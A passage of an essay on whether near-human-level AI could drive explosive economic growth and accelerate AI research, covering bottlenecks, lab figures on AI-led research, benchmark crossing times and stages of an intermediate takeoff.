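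| Share of tasks AI does | Most that output can rise if displaced people do nothing else | Most it can rise if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

At 90 percent, a hundredfold rise in output would transform the world even though growth never becomes infinite. But if the AI is of average ability, ordinary people couldn't do many of the remaining tasks either. Most displaced workers couldn't move to them, and the outcome would be closer to the middle column.

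Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argued that bottlenecks might limit the effects of AI, though they allowed for explosive growth if AI fully automated both production and research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much such bottlenecks, or weak links, matter. They estimate that on individual tasks, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. Most of the growth therefore came from automating more tasks, because weak links soon limited the gains from improving machines at tasks already automated.

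Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern for private business, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even in that scenario, the explosion comes only when the last weak links are gone. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives a small example of a weak link. Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

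These dates are not firm. Jones and Tonetti call their draft preliminary, and they identified which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they describe as heroic. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), written a few weeks before that draft, quotes figures from their paper in which output would be 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

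Other writers expect much faster growth. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, replying to Jones in the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts at least 30 percent by then, expecting automation to come earlier. Jones and Tonetti also cite work on explosive growth from AI that automates production and research, including papers from Epoch AI and an early version of Trammell and Korinek's (2023) review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

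Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter. When an economy has bottlenecks, each additional AI worker adds less, because AI workers keep producing more of what is already plentiful. But if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, growth can still explode. The two groups of economists therefore disagree mainly about how quickly AI will remove the bottlenecks.

Neither of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios covers AI and robots suddenly becoming able to do every job an ordinary adult can learn. That would remove a very large number of weak links at once. Human experts might still have to do the tasks that need exceptional ability, such as designing the next generation of chips. How much those tasks limited growth would depend on whether the economy could make do with existing designs.

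### Building time, energy and chips

An economy that doubles every 18 months would grow fourfold in the three years it might take to build a chip factory. A factory sized for the economy that ordered it would be far too small by the time it opened. In the robot example at the start, an extra two-year wait between paying for a worker and getting it would cut growth from 15 percent a year to about 10 percent. The loop would still run, but the doubling time would rise from five years to seven.

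More workers can sometimes shorten the wait. Robots could work on a building site all night, and a company that expected demand to keep growing could start building several factories before it needed them. But concrete takes time to set, and many experiments have to run for a fixed time. Forethought expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

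Energy might become scarce even sooner than factories. Suppose each AI or robot worker uses one kilowatt. A billion of them would use a terawatt, more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. After ten years of 15 percent growth there would be 4 billion, and they would need more than the world's present supply. The workers could build power stations, but this would add to the cost of each new worker and so slow the growth in their number.

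Raw materials raise the same problem. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reply that whenever raw materials have become scarce in the past, innovation has more than made up for it. But human inventors made those innovations, and it is less clear that AI workers of average ability could do the same. This part of the loop may therefore need some exceptional people, even though the loop was supposed to work without them.

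Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022. Part of this growth came from better chips, and part from companies spending much more on them. That spending can't grow faster than the rest of the economy forever. For this growth to continue, AI would have to earn enough to pay for the next doubling, which it could do only by doing a lot of useful work outside the AI industry.

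### Law and adoption

Governments could slow the loop by requiring people to do certain jobs, or by taking years to approve new factories and power lines. Customers might also insist on being served by a person. Hanson finds that this preference would matter surprisingly little. If human labour keeps a fifth of its former weight, the doubling time is 27 months instead of 18.

That result comes from the Cobb-Douglas function again. In an economy with weak links, a law that reserved a fifth of all tasks for people would cap output, no matter how many robots there were. People could raise the cap by moving to the reserved jobs, but the number of people would limit how far it could rise. The same law could therefore delay an explosion by a few months or prevent it altogether, depending on how easily the economy could do with less of the reserved work.

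Firms might be slow to use AI even where the law allows it. A company has to decide which jobs to hand over, give the AI access to its records and work out who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. AI workers should be easier to adopt than motors, since a firm could instruct them much as it would a new employee. New firms could also use them from the start and take customers from firms that did not.

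A country with strict rules might also fall behind one with looser rules. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think an explosion that needs all three loops may be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states, which have a strong industrial base and more permissive regulation. One such country could start the loop by itself if it had chips, energy and robots. To keep the loop going, the country would need to produce all of these at home or keep buying them from countries that might refuse to sell.

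## What AI has contributed to AI research so far

AI laboratories already use AI to build AI, so researchers can check how strong the feedback is. The most useful figure would be how much research speeds up with each small improvement in models. Nobody has measured this directly, but Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large this speedup would have to be for progress to accelerate by itself, and roughly estimate how large it has been.

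### Three terms

Their condition *a* + *b* × *c* > 1 is hard to test, so they rearrange it into a product of three quantities that laboratories could in principle measure:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

The return to research, which Eth and Davidson call *r*, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. Research effort includes human researchers, AI researchers and chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. They take both to have tripled every year, so their estimate is 1.

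The response of capability to efficiency is how much an AI model improves when its developers have better algorithms but no more chips. In Epoch AI's data, doubling training compute appears to add about 4.5 points to an AI model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If doubling the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect, this term is about 6.5 in the mathematical model, which measures efficiency in natural logs rather than doublings.

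The remaining factor is the response of research effort to capability, which is how much research effort rises when a model scores one point higher. It must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, for the product to be greater than 1.

Suppose a new model scores one point higher, and this raises the laboratory's research effort by 15 percent. The laboratory's algorithms eventually become about 15 percent more efficient, which adds 6.5 × 0.15, or about one point, to the score of a later model, so the process can repeat. But if one point raises research effort by only 9 percent, the next gain is about 0.6 points, the one after that about 0.3, and the total, including the first point, is about 2.4. AI then more than doubles the effect of any improvement from people or new chips, but progress still slows down if the laboratory stops adding them.

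### Where the 9 percent comes from

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual response at 9 percent per point. They start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a more recent survey Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. A response of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

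The fourfold gain is the weakest part of this calculation. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, pointed out in a review of an Anthropic risk report that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. The Anthropic survey also appeared in the documentation for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Even if engineers do work four times as fast, research effort rises less than fourfold, because research also needs chips.

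These problems suggest that the true figure is below 9 percent. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, each would have been worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. It is based on efficiency tripling every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and nothing else changed, the threshold would be about 7 percent, and even the average of 9 percent would exceed it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort were growing tenfold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would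 be about 32 percent.

Another way to estimate the response is to multiply γ, the weight of capability relative to numbers, by the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers. Even if γ is 0.3, the top of the range, a laboratory would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. If γ is 0.15, the whole budget would not quite be enough. No public figures exist for this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

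The calibration is therefore only weak evidence that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. In METR's notes on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They are least certain about how capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the laboratories report

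Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, where AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use with nobody involved.

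This is a very fast rise, but it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Suppose that the 26 percent of work that Claude leads used to take 26 of every 100 hours and now takes people no time. If nothing else changed, researchers would finish the same work in 74 hours, which is about 35 percent faster. They presumably also save time on work where Claude only collaborates, so the total speedup could be larger. But if Claude leads many small projects that nobody would otherwise have done, its share can rise without the next model arriving any sooner.

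Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Until other laboratories publish comparable figures, no one can tell how much of the rise is specific to Anthropic or its method.

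OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A human intern can do assigned work but doesn't usually decide what the laboratory should work on. Such a system is quite close to average human ability on the stronger reading, which requires an AI to be able to learn an occupation about as well as an ordinary adult.

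By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked less in total than humans. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails still adds a full day to the total.

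The agents still needed a lot of help. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful attempts over six months involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI says its researchers are running more experiments than ever, but they also have far more computing power than in 2025. It expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

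Engineers at Anthropic were each adding roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. The company could have AI do more of the reviewing, but copies of the same model may miss one another's mistakes.

### Tests that are too short

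Independent tests avoid some of the problems with figures that companies publish about themselves. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR measures or estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, gives the tasks to models, and calculates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

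Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails to estimate it. If only a few tasks are long enough, one lucky success can move the estimate by many hours. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive, because somebody has to design them and skilled people may have to spend days on each one to show how long it takes.

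So the horizon became unreliable just when it would have been most useful for detecting an acceleration. Other tests have the same problem. In CORE-Bench, which Anthropic describes, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

A long horizon also doesn't show that a model can run a research project, because the tasks in such tests have clear goals and results that can be scored. Cunningham and colleagues report that when the task is to make something faster or better by a fixed measure, models generally outperform people who have had 8 to 40 hours to work on it. In the same company documents, models often failed at complex debugging.

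### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do research that has no fixed measure of success. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it learned from. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and an author of each original paper reviewed the agent's attempt as if for the conference.

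Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credit for experiments, and internet access. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They searched the literature, repaired failing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

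Reviewers gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the choice of experiments poorly justified and the writing very hard to follow. The agent working on tables tried a few possible signals from a model's internal workings, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Kirgis and colleagues looked through the logs to see what had gone wrong. Both agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the human authors' first ideas, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. They also ignored a nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected their papers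 without reading them.

The AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems as the human reviewers. The agents responded by weakening their claims and adding caveats, but never changed the basic approach. They also treated minor complaints as about equally important as serious ones.

This experiment was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, so they may have been less open to a different approach. Human reviewing is unreliable even without these problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But a score of 1 or 2 isn't borderline. Kirgis and colleagues also saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. They plan further tests with newer models,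 which may do better.

Acceptance at a top conference is also a high standard for judging AI of ordinary ability. Many professional researchers have papers rejected, and few could have finished either project in six days. The experiment would be more informative about average human ability if Kirgis and colleagues had given ordinary researchers the same questions and six days to work on them.

### Ability, copies or judgement

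AI systems outperform most people on many tests, but as far as anyone can show, they have not produced a self-sustaining loop. A lack of copies doesn't seem to be the main reason. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If they worked around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 126,000 people with 40-hour weeks, far more than Anthropic employs. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment also could have paid for more help but didn't.

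Running a thousand agents on the same question would help only if somebody could pick out the best paper. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether their AI reviewers could do this, because both papers were bad. The strictest reviewers may have recognised bad research, or they may reject everything.

It is harder to say whether the agents needed to be more intelligent. They understood the questions, had sensible ideas and could do the technical work, so they had the abilities that most people would find hardest to learn. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents failed because they lacked creativity, used poor judgement or got stuck on an early idea.

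Some of the failures look like a lack of ordinary skills. A competent office worker keeps to a page limit, and if she has money and time left and knows that the work isn't good enough, she usually keeps going. The agents were persistent in revising their papers, but they gave up on good ideas after a few hours and then spent days on bad ones. Doctoral students also make this mistake, and one reason they have supervisors is to help them avoid it.

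Other failures involved knowledge that most adults don't have. Only someone who knows the field can tell whether a result is worth publishing or whether an experiment is large enough to settle a question. "Judgement" can therefore mean either common sense about managing a project or the taste of an experienced researcher. Developers might be able to supply the common sense through training or better software without making the model more intelligent. AI of average human ability might be enough to complete the loop if common sense is what is missing, but probably not if taste is.

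Anthropic has some evidence about Claude's research taste, from comparing it with the company's own researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But the result depends heavily on which decisions Anthropic picked, since any adviser looks good if the comparison concentrates on moments when people went wrong. Choosing one next step is also easier than keeping a project on course for months.

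How much this matters depends on how much of AI progress requires open-ended research, and as Kirgis and colleagues say, nobody outside the laboratories knows that. Agents have already beaten experts at making small language models train faster, a task where each change can be judged by whether it saves time. If most progress comes from work like this, agents that couldn't write an acceptable paper could still speed up a laboratory a great deal. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that such gains may soon run out.

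In August 2025, a group of experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple its pace by 2029. A group of forecasters with strong records gave 8 percent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a chance of more than 60 percent that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about a different event and doesn't by itself imply an acceleration, since an AI might take as long to train its successor as people would have. METR points out that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. Much of that speed-up could come from agents that still need a person to choose the question and reject bad papers, as long as the laboratory has enough people to do so.

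## Whether AI would stay near human level

A singularity driven by human-level AI requires AI to stay near that level long enough for growing numbers and falling costs to transform the world. Agents that need a person to choose their questions this year may not need one next year. If AI surpasses the best researchers within months, the process becomes the usual superintelligence scenario, and it hardly matters what a billion ordinary AI workers could have done.

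### The case for a short stay

Walsh criticises a prediction from Bostrom's *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), which Walsh dates to 2002. Bostrom expected machines and people to be "roughly matched" only briefly before people could no longer compete intellectually. He reasoned mostly from the speed of computers. If speed doubled every two years, it would double seven times in the fourteen years after the first human-level AI, and machines could then think 128 times as fast as people. Better software could make this happen sooner.

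The minds in this calculation are only faster, and Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as greater intelligence. Bostrom also allowed that AI research might bring diminishing returns once researchers had made the easy improvements, and he saw no clear way to predict whether it would.

Yudkowsky argues that human ability spans a narrow range. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he draws intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, the last two side by side, and a long empty stretch to the right. He reasons that Einstein's brain has the same parts as the village idiot's, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, while the chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. An AI that moved along this line at a steady pace would take a long time to reach the village idiot and then pass Einstein almost at once. When Yudkowsky showed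 the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

The line has no units, so the drawing can't show who was right. Yudkowsky measures distance by how brains are built, but someone who measured it by what people achieve would put Einstein much further along the line.

A more practical argument is that laboratories can use their discoveries to raise AI's ability as well as the number of copies, which is why Ord calls the labour explosion a lower bound. An algorithm that trains the same model with half the computing power can usually train a better model with all of it. Cunningham and colleagues use figures that imply doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their formula for trading quality against quantity, that improvement is worth as much as having 2 to 4 times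 as many copies of the old model. Using the efficiency gain to run more copies instead would at most double their number. The figures are rough, and a better model may cost more to run, but laboratories have little reason to keep ability fixed.

Progress may not be able to keep accelerating if ability stays fixed. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), software progress speeds up by itself only if the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability are both above 1. If they are 1.4 and 0.7, progress slows down because the lower one is below 1. Fixed ability means no returns to capability, so in this model a labour explosion always slows down. Ord's equation gives a different answer because it assumes that the workers can already do everything the research requires.

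### Data, feedback and cost

Language models learn first from text that people wrote, which contains no examples of work better than the best human work. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, therefore expects human-made data to stop helping once AI roughly matches elite professionals. It acknowledges that developers were already using models to produce training data for other models, and that this might solve the problem.

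In some fields, AI can clearly surpass human level. A Go program can play against itself, and the rules determine who has won. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, notes that in Go and chess, AI took only years to go from matching the best players to being so much stronger that human input no longer helped. In programming and formal mathematics, a computer can also judge the result, by running the tests or checking the proof.

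Most work has no such rules, and its results often arrive slowly. A single copy of an AI can learn from about half a million attempts a year if a program can check each answer in one minute, but from only one if the task is to run a shop for a year. A company could run ten thousand shops at once, but it would still wait a year to find out whether its second idea was better than its first. So AI might far surpass people at proofs while its ability to manage slow projects stays close to that of the people whose records it learned from.

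Each further gain in ability also requires a larger increase in computing power. At 4.5 points per doubling, a gain of 16 points, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, takes about 12 times as much effective computing power. The next 16 points multiply the requirement by about 12 again. Developers have achieved such increases by buying more chips and finding better algorithms. If effective computing power grew only 20 percent a year, a 16-point gain would take more than thirteen years.

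The cost of getting AI to perform at a level it has already reached keeps falling. The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles in which the test-taker has to work out an unfamiliar rule. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) estimates that a person solves a puzzle in a minute or two, which costs $0.30 to $0.60 at median wages, and that AI costs 10 to 100 times as much for comparable performance. Above $2 per puzzle, extra spending brought steeply diminishing returns. But the survey also lists a Google model that scored 84.7 percent on the first version of the test for $0.17 per puzzle, less than a person would cost.

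If new ability became expensive enough while old ability kept getting cheaper, laboratories would have a reason to keep AI at the same level. Suppose a doubling of efficiency added only 2 index points instead of 4.5. Those 2 points would be worth 1.3 to 1.8 times as many copies, so doubling the number of copies would be better. AI could then stay at about the same level for years, even if no natural barrier or law kept it there.

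### How close people are to a limit

AI might also slow down because human intelligence could be nearer a limit than most people suppose. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a post its author labels "free speculation", questions a common argument for vastly superhuman AI. The argument is that people are much more intelligent than animals, so the range of possible intelligence must be very wide, and it would be surprising if people were at the top of it.

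The author doubts that people are much more intelligent than animals. People may have an innate capacity for complex language that other species lack, and otherwise be only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, say one and a half times. Language lets people exchange complicated ideas and build on earlier generations' knowledge, which might be enough to explain spacecraft and computers. But a species can gain language only once. If most of the human advantage came from that step, people should not expect another of the same size, and the future might contain "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

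An AI genius is still well above average human ability, so the post doesn't predict that AI would stay at the human level. In the discussion below the post, the author adds that strong self-improvement on fixed hardware is possible only if the first human-level AI is very far from making the best use of that hardware. The brain's methods may already be close to optimal for most kinds of thinking, meaning that no other method could do much better in one respect without doing worse in another. The author doesn't claim to know this, and expects AI to have far more "cognitive force" in any case, because people can run it faster and give it more memory and data. Growth would then depend on resources such as chips, which people could control.

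Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, another post from the time of GPT-4, suggests how such a limit might work. Solving open-ended problems requires picking out the few relevant facts from everything one knows, and this may get exponentially harder as problems become more complex. If so, people may already be near the point where more intelligence brings little benefit. The post leaves open whether this is true.

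One commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* replies that evolution has had no time to make people good at programming or mathematics, because both are very recent. The commenter's example is the ReLU, a simple rule for passing signals through a neural network. A paper in *Nature* explained one of its advantages in 2000, but the field ignored it for about a decade, and it became dominant only around 2015. The post's author answers that even a nearly optimal mind can't examine everything closely, so it would also miss things that look obvious afterwards.

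The ReLU story is better evidence for the value of having many workers than for the value of higher intelligence. A person of ordinary ability with enough time could have tested each forgotten idea in the old papers, and a laboratory with a million AI workers could assign them to do it. Another commenter raises a stronger objection to a limit near human level, quoting a saying that people are only just intelligent enough to have taken over the world, since cleverer ancestors would have done it sooner. If the first species able to build a civilisation promptly built one, there is no reason to expect its intelligence to be near the maximum possible.

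### Fifty years in chess

In many games, AI didn't cross the range of human ability quickly, which suggests the range is wider than in Yudkowsky's drawing. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a 1957 program that played at the level of a human beginner, with a rating of about 800. No program had a higher rating than every human player until 2006, when Rybka reached 2902, compared with Kasparov's 2851. Crossing the range therefore took 49 years, though the sources for the early ratings are poor.

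AI Impacts gives over 30 years for AI to cross the human range in Go, and about 20 years for it to get from beginner to high professional level in the computer game StarCraft. Image recognition took only 3 years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives about 38 years. Programs reached perfect play, the limit of skill in draughts, in 2007, thirteen years after they had passed the best people.

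Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year on average until 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. Reaching human level therefore seems to have had no effect on the pace. At 43 points a year, a program takes more than thirty years to go from an average player's rating of 1500 to Kasparov's.

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander tries to reconcile Yudkowsky's drawing with these crossing times, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts had pointed out. Grace's explanation is that people differ in ability because they carry different harmful mutations. Breaking a random part can easily make a machine worse, so large differences between people reveal little about how hard it is to build something better than the best of them. Alexander thinks this does not explain the gap between a mouse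 and an average person.

Alexander also considers the possibility that brains are not made for chess. He imagines a girl with a powerful computer that her parents have locked to run only *Minecraft*, a building game. She needs a calculator, so she builds a very slow one out of blocks inside the game. Weak chess players may be using their brains in this roundabout way, while masters have found a more direct way to use theirs. But driving suits the brain well, and when Alexander wrote, self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst drivers and the best.

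He thinks the best explanation is that the human range really is wide. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that reached the chimpanzee's level in five years and continued at the same pace would reach the average person's level 25 years after it began and Einstein's 25 years after that.

Even if the human range is wide, AI might cross it quickly. Alexander points out that if evolution took people so far beyond chimpanzees in a short time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares this to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. AI progress had not looked like that when he wrote, but he thought it might after some critical point.

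Small differences between human brains could also produce a wide range of results, because differences in ability compound. In an example from Second Thoughts, a weaker programmer makes a plan with twice as many steps and takes twice as long over each step, so the project takes four times as long. On a large project with many layers of planning, the difference would be much bigger. By the same reasoning, a small improvement in an AI could take it through much of the range of human results, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

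Games may also be a biased sample. A commenter on Slate Star Codex suggested that people compare themselves with computers only where both have a chance of winning, so nobody holds contests in compiling spreadsheets. Computers surpassed everyone at arithmetic so quickly that it rarely appears in lists of how long computers took to cross the range of human ability. Leaving out such cases makes the typical crossing look slower than it was.

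### Months on newer tests

Recent crossings have been much faster. On ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzle test, human test-takers averaged 60 percent. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a best AI score of 3 percent for May 2025 and treats anything below 5 percent as little more than noise. By February 2026, nine months later, the best score was 84.6 percent, well above the human average. AI hadn't necessarily passed the best people, since the test includes only tasks that at least two people had solved.

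The third version puts the test-taker in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to discover the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a score based on how many actions an AI needs compared with a good human player. The ratio is squared, so an AI that needs ten times as many actions as the person gets 1 percent, and one that needs twice as many gets 25 percent. Going from four times as many actions to twice as many raises the score by 19 points, but going from twice as many to the same number raises it by 75. The scale therefore makes progress look especially sudden as an AI gets close to human level.

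The best AI score was about 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. In September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI's model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software. If Astra was equally efficient on every level, it took about 26 percent more actions than the human player. It scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the material it can draw on as it works. The software around the model thus determined whether it scored below human level or equal to it.

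These results suggest that the games of the last century are a poor guide to how long a crossing takes now. Chess programmers in the 1970s had very slow computers, and each program could only play chess, whereas developers now improve one model at many tasks together. But on a test designed to defeat current AI, scores will start low and probably then rise steeply. A nine-month crossing on one kind of puzzle also doesn't mean that AI would cross as quickly on everything an ordinary adult can do.

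### Where people are still ahead

Some things that nearly everyone can do remained difficult for AI in late 2026, many of which involve looking carefully. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on visual tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three human participants averaged 96.1 percent. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 percent and solved none in 11 of the 17 task types. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) tested 38 models on questions that people find easy, and none scored above 60 percent on those that depend on fine visual detail, such as counting objects.

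Both tests date from July, before GPT-6 Astra came out. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra in November on 125 spatial puzzles solved by clicking and dragging, such as getting a sofa round the corner of a corridor. People solved 94.1 percent of them, in 33 seconds on average, and Astra solved 74.1 percent. The gap was widest on puzzles that involve following moving objects, where people scored 94.7 percent and Astra 52 percent. The strongest models failed mostly by misreading the screen.

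This weakness may be temporary. Ding and colleagues trained a small model on 55,000 correct solutions generated by their software, and its success rate rose from 1.6 to 33.1 percent, slightly above that of the best openly available model. They also selected puzzles that people find easy, so the results show that AI has weak spots but not how common they are. Poor vision hardly hinders an AI that edits training code, but it would greatly hinder a robot building a chip factory, so a lack of abilities that the software loop doesn't need could delay the economic loop.

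### Why there may be no moment at the average

Another explanation Alexander mentions for the long crossing times is that AI was never really at human level during them. It was far above people at some parts of a task, far below them at others, and in the human range only on average. His example is the self-driving car, which had excellent reflexes and didn't get lost but coped badly with ice or animals running into the road.

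When an AI reaches average human ability depends on which abilities are counted. Suppose an AI passes the average adult at proving theorems in 2024, at writing reports in 2025, at following moving objects in 2027 and at learning a new job over several months in 2030. Someone who cares mostly about office work might say it reached the average level in 2025, while someone who hires warehouse staff might say 2027. It is not at least average at all four until 2030, and by then it has had six more years to improve at proofs, so it may be better than any living mathematician.

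AI that is at least average at everything would therefore probably be far above average in many fields from the start. Before that, AI with an average overall score would still lack some abilities that almost every adult has, and people would have to supply them. In the example, employers would need people to learn unfamiliar jobs until 2030, however good the AI was at mathematics. The length of this period would depend on which necessary ability improved most slowly, unless governments decided to hold AI at some level. That ability may well be one with slow feedback, such as learning a job, and the nine months on ARC-AGI-2 are little help in predicting how long it would take.

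## What an intermediate takeoff would look like

Writers on AI use "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI that transforms the world or far exceeds human ability. In an intermediate takeoff, large numbers of AIs near human level do most of the transforming over several years. This could happen because some necessary ability improves slowly, or because governments or companies deliberately hold AI back.

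### Four stages

In the first stage, which has already begun, AI assists researchers who choose the questions and check the results. As Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains, early systems such as OpenAI's programming model Codex speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and near-human ones could do the vast majority of it. The main limit at this stage is the time of experienced researchers, many of whom work for a few laboratories. Laboratories would publicly report huge amounts of AI-written code but release new models about as often as before.

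In the second stage, AI could do a researcher's whole job, and laboratories would run a very large number of copies. Chips would be scarcer than researchers, because the copies and their experiments would compete for chips. This would give a lot of influence to companies that make chips or own data centres, and to governments that can block chip exports. Laboratories would spend far more on running AI than on salaries, and better models would probably appear more often.

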